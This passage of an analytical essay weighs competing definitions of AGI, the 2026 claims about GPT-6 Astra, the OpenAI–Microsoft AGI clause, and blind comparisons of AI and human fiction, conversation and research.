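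The objection is weaker against Chollet's requirement, because almost everyone can learn new skills, including people who do badly at school. A particular test of learning can still be too hard for many of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task without special training. Between two and ten people tried each task, so one that eight out of ten people failed could still have counted as solvable by humans. If a test instead counts the moves needed to finish a game, about half of any group will need more than the group's median. Because few individuals might solve every task, it would be unreasonable to require a perfect score from a machine on the grounds that each task is solvable by humans.

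Continual learning is the hardest case. Henry Molaison, an American patient, lost the ability to form new conscious long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He could still talk, reason and solve puzzles, and his IQ remained normal. He could also improve at some movements with practice, even though he didn't remember practising. Nobody concluded that he had stopped being generally intelligent. A language model that can use what it learned in training but can't form new long-term memories is in a somewhat similar position, so this limitation alone doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence in the sense Chen and his co-authors have in mind. But Molaison couldn't live independently, and he couldn't have worked as a magazine editor. OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, so a comparable inability to learn on the job would probably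 rule a system out.

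## The view that the question has no definite answer

A model that can't learn on the job could therefore be an AGI by one definition and not by another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies several families of definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only if AGI meant performance on tasks. It failed if AGI meant a high position on a scale of capability, a human range of mental abilities, or efficient learning. If AGI meant economic value, the answer depended on how much human labour AI could replace, which the evidence didn't show. One author chose and scored all the definitions, so someone else might get somewhat different results.

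Some researchers think the question is a bad one, for different reasons. Some think that even people don't have general intelligence. Others think the term "AGI" means nothing until someone says which tasks count. Still others accept the term but think that nothing in particular happens when a system first qualifies as AGI.

### Whether people have general intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) takes the most radical position. It argues that evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, such as walking, seeing and planning, and that we think of ourselves as general because we don't notice what we can't do. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player ever, but a program that plays much better isn't hard to write. On this view, Carlsen is good at chess only by the standards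 of humans, who are bad at it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said the brain, given enough time, memory and data, could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people always have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

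A count of possible rules supports their view. Suppose a rule answers yes or no to every combination of thirty yes-or-no facts. There are 2^30 combinations, over a billion, so there are more than 2 to the power of a billion possible rules. Most of these rules have no pattern and can be learned only by memorising over a billion answers. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method is best for every problem.

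But hardly anyone wants to learn a rule without a pattern. General practice doesn't include brain surgery, but we still call it general because it covers most of the problems patients bring. Chen and his co-authors likewise say that general intelligence need not be universal. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this use of "general" inconsistent and worry that it leads researchers to copy people instead of building something better. That worry may be a good reason to choose another research goal, but we can still ask whether a system has the range of abilities that people have.

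Their own goal is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. What counts as "important" is about as open to dispute as what counts as "general". They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, so they, like Chollet, would learn little about its progress from one excellent story.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus makes a milder complaint in *Turing cycles*. He thinks Chen and his co-authors slide from "general intelligence", which people have, to "artificial general intelligence", a term that suggests superintelligence or the robots of science fiction. A reader may grant that a model has abilities comparable to a person's and then seem to have agreed to something much grander. Chen and his co-authors do say that AGI need not be superintelligent, so their argument doesn't depend on the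 slide, but their readers may still make it. Magnus also thinks that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, and that the answer to their question may therefore be yes in one sense and no in another.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to make this kind of relativity precise. He says that a claim of AGI is undefined, and so not even false, unless it specifies four things: the family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. One can then define a system's generality as its expected score,

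G = E[Π(τ, A; B)],

where A is the system, B is its budget of time, memory, computing power and so on, τ is a task drawn at random from the chosen mix, and Π is the score on that task.

Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of short writing tasks and 40% of long projects. Its expected score is 89.5% if nine in ten tasks are short pieces of writing, but 45.5% if nine in ten are long projects. Nothing about the model determines which mix to use. Majumdar says the standard "as good as a human" doesn't settle the matter either, because people differ in education, culture and tools, and each is good at a limited range of things.

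He also argues that tiny changes in the mix of tasks can destroy generality. How worrying this is depends on the kind of change. If scores run from 0 to 1 and we replace 1% of the tasks, the expected score can change by at most 0.01, so only a system very close to the pass mark could go from passing to failing. Slightly rewording every task could lower the score far more, since a model might fail all the reworded versions. The medical models that Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention had a weakness of this sort. Researchers can test whether another model has it.

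Majumdar's last result is that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a theorem of the logician Henry Rice shows that the same is true of almost any question about what programs do, including whether a program will ever print the word "hello". Programmers still learn a great deal about particular programs by running them.

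Majumdar is right that anyone who claims AGI should say which tasks they mean. But the choice of tasks doesn't always affect the answer. If a system scored at least 90% on every kind of task under discussion, its expected score on any mix of them would also be at least 90%. The mix matters so much now because current systems' abilities are so uneven.

### Whether AGI would be an event

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus less on whether the term has a meaning than on whether anyone should act on it. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and it changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity.

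People who hold this view also distinguish an AI's capability from its power. Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, which are capabilities. It also includes giving directions to people and ordering materials, which a system can do only if people let it. On this view, even if we knew for certain that a model writes like a great novelist, we would know little about its effects on the world.

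Narayanan and Kapoor find a fault in each kind of definition. Definitions based on what happens inside a system are hard to apply. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that do well on them but may be of little use elsewhere. OpenAI defines general intelligence as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a fact about the world rather than the system, since an AI can't outperform medical researchers, for instance, if nobody allows it to run experiments on patients.

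This last criticism goes too far. A surgeon whose hospital has closed can still operate, and we can likewise ask what an AI could do if people let it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no laboratory can imitate real workplaces well enough to find out. If they are right, it is hard to know whether a system meets OpenAI's definition before people put it to work, but the system may still meet it.

They acknowledge that they could be wrong about sudden change if AI systems began to improve themselves without limit, and they want early warning of such self-improvement. They add that definitions of AGI wouldn't provide this warning, since a system could be AGI without being close to unlimited self-improvement.

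### The announcements of September 2026

The question came up in practice when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that people might one day look back and say AGI was created "about this time", and perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was now more of a concept for the company's mission, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

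Three days later, Huang wrote more bluntly that "AGI has arrived", in a post that also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. The Next Web (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, which is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. Not long before, Huang had called the term "AGI" effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

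Since neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, AGI Society compared Astra against a long list of tests that researchers had proposed. Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society's table gives evidence from earlier GPT models instead of results for Astra. The society notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. It concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

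Some of the proposals would be much harder to run than a benchmark. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, so Astra would need a robot to attempt it. Nils Nilsson suggested that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people get paid for, and testing that fairly could take months. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, proposed ten tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus's untested estimate was that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

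Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that a declaration of AGI would change nothing. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the stock market, at least, didn't seem to react to Huang's declaration. This fits their prediction but only weakly supports it, since investors who didn't believe Huang would have behaved the same way.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

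A few months earlier, a declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI could have led to Microsoft losing its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the term in the two companies' agreements that provided for this. In the original version, according to *Why there is no AGI* (natlikethat), OpenAI's board could make the declaration by itself. The board would have been judging a question in which its own company had a large stake, using a charter definition that nobody knew how to test.

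In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure profit, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A company might earn that much from a very good advertising program, or give a real AGI away and earn nothing. Because the reported wording concerned the ability to generate profits, the parties could also have argued about whether the systems had that ability before the profits were earned.

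OpenAI (2025) announced a new arrangement in October, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The panel would have made it harder for OpenAI to decide in its own favour, but its members would still have needed a definition, and the announcement didn't give one. A panel that included Chen might have reached a different verdict from one that included Marcus.

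In April 2026 the companies replaced the trigger with dates. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032, and the revenue payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The companies may have had other commercial reasons, so the change doesn't prove that the old clause was unworkable. But a contract needs a condition that both sides will recognise when it is met, even if one of them loses money by admitting it. Insurers solve a similar problem by listing the diagnoses they will pay for, instead of promising to pay when a customer is in poor health. A contract or law about AI could similarly name particular abilities and specify how to test for them.

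Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a declaration would have no implications for business. The clause was an exception, since a declaration in 2025 could have deprived Microsoft of valuable rights. They could fairly reply that this effect came from the contract rather than from anything about the AI system.

### Moving the goalposts

Each side in the dispute accuses the other of changing the standard. Some complain that critics demand something harder whenever a machine succeeds. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, including programs that won at chess and Go. Others complain that people who announce AGI have quietly redefined it as something easier, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues say of Chen and his co-authors.

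A critic can have a good reason to demand more after a system succeeds. People once thought that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well. Then Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, and this showed that strong chess was possible without general intelligence. In the terms used earlier, P(S | not G) turned out to be higher than people had assumed, so a chess victory became weaker evidence. But a critic who discounts every success needs to show each time that the system could have succeeded without general intelligence, for instance because the developers had trained it on nearly identical problems. Otherwise no result could change the critic's mind. People who claim that a system has general intelligence also need a good reason if they lower the requirement after it fails.

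Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped Hendrycks and colleagues write their definition, then answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, several of which look more like superintelligence. The timing partly supports Marcus, because he and Brundage published the tasks at the end of 2024, before the definition came out in 2025. Still, the tasks include writing Pulitzer-quality books, while the definition requires a clear paragraph about exercise. Marcus has endorsed both, so he should say which one a system has to meet.

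ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI is easier to defend, because the foundation had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The refusal looks like a retreat only because Semafor had reported that the test would serve as a warning when AGI arrived.

Some apparent changes in the standard for general intelligence are long-standing disagreements between people. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI arrived when models began to have language, even though they were barely articulate, and he has held roughly this view since 2023. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. The same model could meet Agüera y Arcas's standard and fail Bach's without either man having changed his mind.

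### Clear cases of a vague term

According to ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI because AGI is supposed to be general. There is no single test for health either. Doctors can't say exactly how much pain or breathlessness makes someone unhealthy, and a person can be fit enough for a desk job but not to fly an airliner. A marathon runner may have severe depression. But disputes about borderline cases give us no reason to doubt that a child with pneumonia is ill.

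AGI has clear cases too. A pocket calculator isn't an AGI by any of the definitions discussed so far, and neither is a program that writes superb stories and does nothing else. A system would meet almost every definition based on ability if it could do nearly all the intellectual work of skilled people, learn new jobs as they do, and keep this up for years with little supervision, although people who require understanding or experience might still object.

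Astra falls between these cases because it did far better on some tests than on others. Whether it is an AGI depends on which abilities one requires and how good they have to be, so people who agree on all its scores can still disagree about the label. Once they specify their requirements, they can often check whether Astra meets them.

The comparison with health has a limit. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people never stop disagreeing about some concepts, partly because they use the words to express approval as well as to describe. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests that intelligence is partly such a concept. If so, better tests may settle what a borderline system can do without ending the argument over whether it deserves to be called intelligent.

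## What blind comparisons of creative work show

Even people who agree on a definition of AGI can disagree about how good a machine's creative work is. The usual test is a blind comparison, in which the judges don't know who made what. But such a comparison may measure any of four things that are easy to confuse: how good the judges are at spotting a machine, how good the work is, how carefully someone picked the samples, or how wide a range of work the maker can produce.

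### A Chopin mazurka by computer

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that a program could write moving music only if it had something like a full human mind. The program would have to make its own way through the world and feel what happened to it. In the essay *Sounds Like Bach*, he recalls calling it a "grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" to think that a machine could produce the pieces Bach or Chopin didn't live to write.

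In 1995 Douglas Hofstadter came across a book by the composer David Cope containing a mazurka in Chopin's style by Cope's program EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence). Hofstadter had played the fifty or sixty real mazurkas dozens of times and was certain that nobody could fool him about Chopin. He played EMI's mazurka several times at the piano and grew more confused and surprised. Years later he was still unsure what to make of his old opinion.

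EMI was nothing like the mind he had described. It had never been anywhere or felt anything, and it could only compose. In the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, Cope explains that it analyses the music in its database and composes new pieces in the same style without copying any of them exactly. Yet in a blind test that Hofstadter organised, the audience took EMI's work for real Bach. The pianist Winifred Kerner played one piece by Bach and two in his style, one by EMI and one by the music theorist Steve Larson. The Computer History Museum also reports that the first three reviews of an album of EMI's Bach complained about stiff playing by the computer-controlled piano, which upset Cope because he had wanted the critics to discuss the composing. Kerner played all three pieces in the blind test, so stiff computer playing couldn't distract the audience.

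As with Deep Blue's victory at chess, EMI's success made a convincing mazurka much weaker evidence of general intelligence than people had assumed.

But one narrow success doesn't show that all later successes are narrow. We know that EMI was narrow because it could do nothing except compose music. A language model that writes a good story can also answer questions about contracts, so we can't assume that it resembles EMI. EMI also needed Chopin to invent the style first, so Hofstadter might still be right about what it takes to become a great composer, even if he was wrong about what it takes to imitate one. Finally, an audience that hears one mazurka doesn't know how many worse ones the program wrote.

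### Five minutes with a stranger

A conversation is harder to prepare in advance than a concert because the judge can choose the topic. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a version of Turing's game in which an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. The interrogator had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The analysis included 1,023 games.

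Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it had a detailed prompt. Guessing would have produced a figure of about 50%, so they noticed a difference between the model and the real people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same prompt, won 56% of its games, while the 1960s program ELIZA won 23%. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were paying enough attention to reject a weak imitation most of the time.

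The detailed prompt told the model to behave like a shy, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses some slang, leaves out full stops, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Jones and Bergen picked this persona after trying five prompts, but they tested it on new participants, so the 73% isn't the luckiest of several results. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was still told to convince the interrogator that it was human, but it won only 36% of its games. Undergraduates judged it to be the human in 28% of those games and Prolific participants in 42%. The undergraduates may have done better because they could ask a fellow student about things they both knew, such as where to have lunch on campus.

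Jones and Bergen think it makes no difference whether the credit goes to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, since developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That is a good answer if we only want to know whether a machine can pass for a person. But the persona made the task easier, because people don't expect a bored teenager to explain a sonnet, and that matters if we want to know how intelligent the machine is.

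The conversations were also very short, with a median of eight messages, so an interrogator may have seen only a few dozen of the model's words. Shieber's argument that a machine can't simply store its replies requires a conversation of about 140 words. Few interrogators asked the kind of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most successful interrogators said something strange or told the model to ignore its instructions. Some interrogators took ignorance as a sign that they were talking to a human, and this was one of the more reliable clues.

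Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a machine seems and doesn't directly test intelligence. Their experiment measures how well ordinary people can tell a person from a machine in a few minutes of chat. We would learn far more about the machine from an hour with an examiner who followed up every answer, as Turing imagined.

### Expert readers and other readers

Writing can pass for human without being good, so Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the quality of AI prose with that of skilled writers. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which offer the highest degree in creative writing. The writers and three AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The judges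 were the MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without labels, and chose the better written one or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style.

In one condition, the models received the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. In another, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author. They cut the books into short passages, had a model describe what happened in each, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the passages. They left out the passages the test was based on.

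The table gives odds ratios, where a number above 1 means readers preferred the AI and a number below 1 means they preferred the human. The last column converts the result for the fine-tuned models into the estimated chance that a reader would choose the AI excerpt.

| Readers | Judged on | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI | Chance of choosing fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
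| MFA-trained | Quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General | Style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| General | Quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio of 1.87 corresponds to experts preferring the AI excerpt for quality about 58% of the time, a much weaker preference than nearly two to one. The ratio is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. At 58%, those odds are 58/42 (about 1.38) and 42/58 (about 0.72), and dividing the first by the second gives about 1.9. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the experts' real rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 63%.

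Still, fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. Revista Bula's *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro* puts the estimated chance that an expert would prefer ChatGPT's writing for its quality at 19.3% before fine-tuning and 57.8% after. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so nobody could choose the best of many attempts.

Experts disliked the prompted excerpts partly because they were full of clichés, and fine-tuning largely removed the clichés. Fine-tuning worked about as well for authors who had written little as for those who had written a lot. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that GPT-4o could already write better prose and that fine-tuning mostly removed its faults. If so, the prompted excerpts show GPT-4o's usual writing rather than its best. Chakrabarty and colleagues used models from 2024, so current models may write better without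 fine-tuning.

The human competitors were paid $75 an excerpt to imitate another author, so the model was not compared with great novelists at their best. The human writers had twenty sample passages to work from, while the fine-tuned model had the author's complete works. Both sides also received a detailed account of what should happen in the passage, so they hardly had to invent a plot. In interviews for a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), the expert writers said they had lost confidence in their own taste. According to Revista Bula, one said the machine's humour and irony had surprised her, but pointed out that she had judged excerpts, not a novel. Another said she had been short of time and had treated the writing as a paid task, although the experiment set no time limit.

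The study measures the quality of short passages by the standards of two groups, experts and general readers. Experts strongly disliked the prompted AI's prose, but general readers already preferred it to the human writing. General readers also agreed very little with one another about the quality of the fine-tuned AI's excerpts, while experts mostly agreed about which were better than the human ones and which were worse. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, general readers scored 0.12 and experts scored 0.67.

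A quiz in The New York Times in March 2026 had far more readers but much less material. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI's writing. Tures, in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, describes the quiz as five pairs of short passages. In *AI or Humans?*, mleddy (2026) complains that an AI chose the human passages before writing its own versions, and that not all of the human passages were especially good. With so many readers, chance can hardly explain the 54% majority for these five pairs. But five different pairs might easily have given a majority for the humans, so the result applies mostly to the passages that the AI selected.

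### Poems, stories and labels

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists several earlier studies that seemed to contradict one another. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that ordinary readers couldn't distinguish AI poems from those of famous poets, including Shakespeare, and rated the AI's more highly. In the same year, another team found that critics ranked the novelist Patricio Pron's stories above GPT-4's. Both results could be correct because the studies used different readers and different kinds of writing. A critic may like a poem for the same qualities that puzzle a casual reader. General readers' approval is also a less independent check than critics' approval if developers trained the model on the preferences of people like those general readers.

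A 2026 study from Villanova University had 1,682 readers judge stories instead of excerpts. Three were by human authors, and three were versions that an AI had generated from them. Readers found the AI's versions more immersive, according to 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), and couldn't tell which stories came from an AI, according to dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). These stories are better evidence about the hypothetical story than a 450-word excerpt is, since a story needs an ending. But the AI started from stories that people had already written, so the study is weak evidence of whether it could have thought of them. As with the quiz, the large number of readers also can't make up for the small number of texts, which here was only three pairs.

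These comparisons need to be blind because people judge a text differently once they think they know its source. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) compared passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial anecdote in many styles, with GPT-4's versions. Some of the 556 participants saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Participants favoured whatever was labelled as human, and so did 13 AI models given the same task. The readers who condemned the Commonwealth prizewinner after hearing the allegation may have been right about it, but their opinions weren't a blind test of its quality.

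### Whole books

A test of whole books should show more about planning and memory than a test of excerpts, because a novelist has to remember in chapter twenty what a character promised in chapter two. Chakrabarty and colleagues used excerpts partly because they thought the models of the time couldn't write thousands of words on their own while maintaining the plot, themes and quality, though they expected later models to be able to.

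Researchers have since generated whole books but haven't tested them as thoroughly as the excerpts. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) used books averaging about 49,000 words. Readers judged five random passages from each book and then answered questions about the whole book, including how coherent the story was and how surprising the ending was. This evaluation was meant only to check that the text was reasonable. The readers' agreement was slight (0.17 on a scale like the one above), perhaps because the books were so long and the judgements so subjective. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) extended this approach to several languages, again with five passages per book and two readers for each.

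Sampling passages is a poor way to find faults that occur only in long works. Suppose the five passages make up a tenth of a book in which a character dies and then appears alive many chapters later. If each of these scenes has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample, a reader will see both only about one time in a hundred. Reading the whole book would avoid this problem, but it takes much longer.

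*From Personas to Plot* (2026) studied stories of 20 and 100 pages and used language models to read and score them. The researchers checked a sample of the scores without knowing which system had produced each story. This approach can show whether one method of generating stories scores higher than another, but not whether readers would prefer the result to a human writer's novel.

The journalist David Corn read a whole AI novel. *I asked AI to write a novel. It’s not so bad* (Corn, 2026) describes how he gave Claude one paragraph about a failed writer who secretly publishes a chatbot's novel, and had fifteen chapters a few minutes later. Claude had added a daughter who suggests that the writer tell his story. Corn concluded that the novel "isn't so bad", but he knew that Claude had written it, had supplied the plot himself, and had no human novel on the same subject to compare it with.

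Judges and publishers read whole works and don't expect a machine, but the prizes and contracts they award can provide the missing blind test only if people know afterwards who wrote the book, and often they don't. Corn mentions that Macmillan cancelled a $2 million deal for a crime novel because of suspicions about AI. Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026) reports that the Goncourt prize removed a novel by Thélyson Orélien from its long list after someone posted a result from the AI detector Pangram. Orélien denies using AI and says he drafted the novel in 2019. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* reports that the short story that won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing was under investigation in November, and that the author's agency maintained that the work was his own.

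Detectors can't reliably fill this gap. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram flagged none of the human excerpts and 97% of the prompted AI excerpts, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. So a clean result doesn't prove that a person wrote a text. Even a 1% false positive rate would lead to about ten false accusations for every thousand human-written books checked.

### A hundred stories by the same machine

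Suppose the model in the hypothetical case writes a hundred stories and a different editor reads each one. Every editor might believe that a professional wrote the one they read. Then someone reads all hundred and finds that forty are about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter from his dead wife. The editors made no mistake, but they couldn't tell from one story how often the model repeats itself.

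The best-known evidence of such repetition comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers and score how similar the lists were. A score near 1 means two answers are very similar. When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were often similar too, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company gave exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

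In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But two people who write about time will use some of the same words even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs of these answers typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that answers to different requests are not a proper baseline.

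Schaeffer and colleagues also found that models repeat themselves. In their sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river, so two picked at random would both mention one about 65% of the time. But they object that nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. A model that gives the most common human answer may just be reflecting what people write. They tried to collect answers from people online but didn't use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

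In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) avoided that difficulty by using stories people had already posted on Reddit in answer to 44 writing prompts. They chose popular stories of 200 to 300 words, in pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other so that neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Ten models wrote stories from the same prompts. Annotators then read a reference story and two others, and said which of the two had a narrative closer to the reference story's. When the reference was by one model and the other two stories were by a different model and a person, they chose the model's story 91% of the time.

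When the reference story was by a person, the annotators judged a model's story to be more like it than another person's story 73% of the time, though there were only 11 such cases. An automated version of the test, which agreed with the annotators in 82% of judgements, gave a similar result over many more cases. This can happen if the model's story is close to an average of human stories, because an average can be closer to two extremes than they are to each other, as 5 is closer to both 1 and 9 than 1 is to 9. Thennal D K and Hatzel think the strongest models write this kind of average story. If they are right, a model's story can look perfectly human by itself while a set of its stories looks much less varied than a set by people.

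The human stories came from many authors, so it's fair to object to comparing them with the stories of a single model. One author who answered the same prompt twice might also repeat herself. But this doesn't explain why different models' stories were so alike, since different models are the closest machine equivalent of different authors.

Other studies have found repetition in particular parts of a story. *Echoes in AI* (2025) had models write alternative continuations of the same story. Plot elements from one model's stories often recurred in its other attempts and in another model's, while plot elements from human stories rarely recurred. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) examines how models reuse characters' names, which a reader of a single story couldn't notice. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) finds that language models follow rigid plot formulas in Chinese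 genre fiction and concludes that they can't understand what the parts of a plot are for. The repetition doesn't prove that, since a detective novelist may understand a formula well and still use it in every book.

It is less clear whether better instructions would solve the problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers became much more varied by several measures. Excluding answers that were too hard to classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, but the models' stories still resembled one another much more than they resembled the human ones. So it may be easier to vary a model's images and phrasing than its plots.

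A person who writes only one plot can still be generally intelligent, so a model's repetition doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence. But a hundred stories that share a few plots should count as weaker evidence of general intelligence than a hundred independent successes. To measure range, researchers could give each judge ten stories by one model and ten by one human author, all written for the same ten requests, and ask which set they would rather publish as a book.

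## What research produced by AI shows

Unlike a story, a research paper has to be correct as well as win its readers' approval. Research usually takes five steps: choosing a question, finding a method, carrying it out, checking the result, and judging whether it matters. Suppose the frogs in one valley are dying. A biologist has to decide the deaths are worth explaining, think of comparing the fungi in ponds with and without dead frogs, collect and analyse the samples, rule out contamination, and work out whether the answer matters for frogs elsewhere. She may repeat these steps several times, since a failed test can mean she chose the wrong method or even the wrong question.

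A finished paper doesn't show who did which part of the work. If a machine analysed the samples and a biologist did everything else, the paper could be excellent without being evidence that the machine can choose a research question. So we need to know what people contributed before we can learn much about a system's intelligence from its research.

### Papers that passed peer review

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller meetings, usually with lower standards than the conference itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the system generated the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Reviewers who didn't know who had written the papers scored one of the three above the acceptance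 threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand. The system therefore took the first three steps, at least within the workshop's theme, while people did the decisive checking and judged whether the work was worth presenting.

In the same year, the company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. People helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the conference's reviewers.

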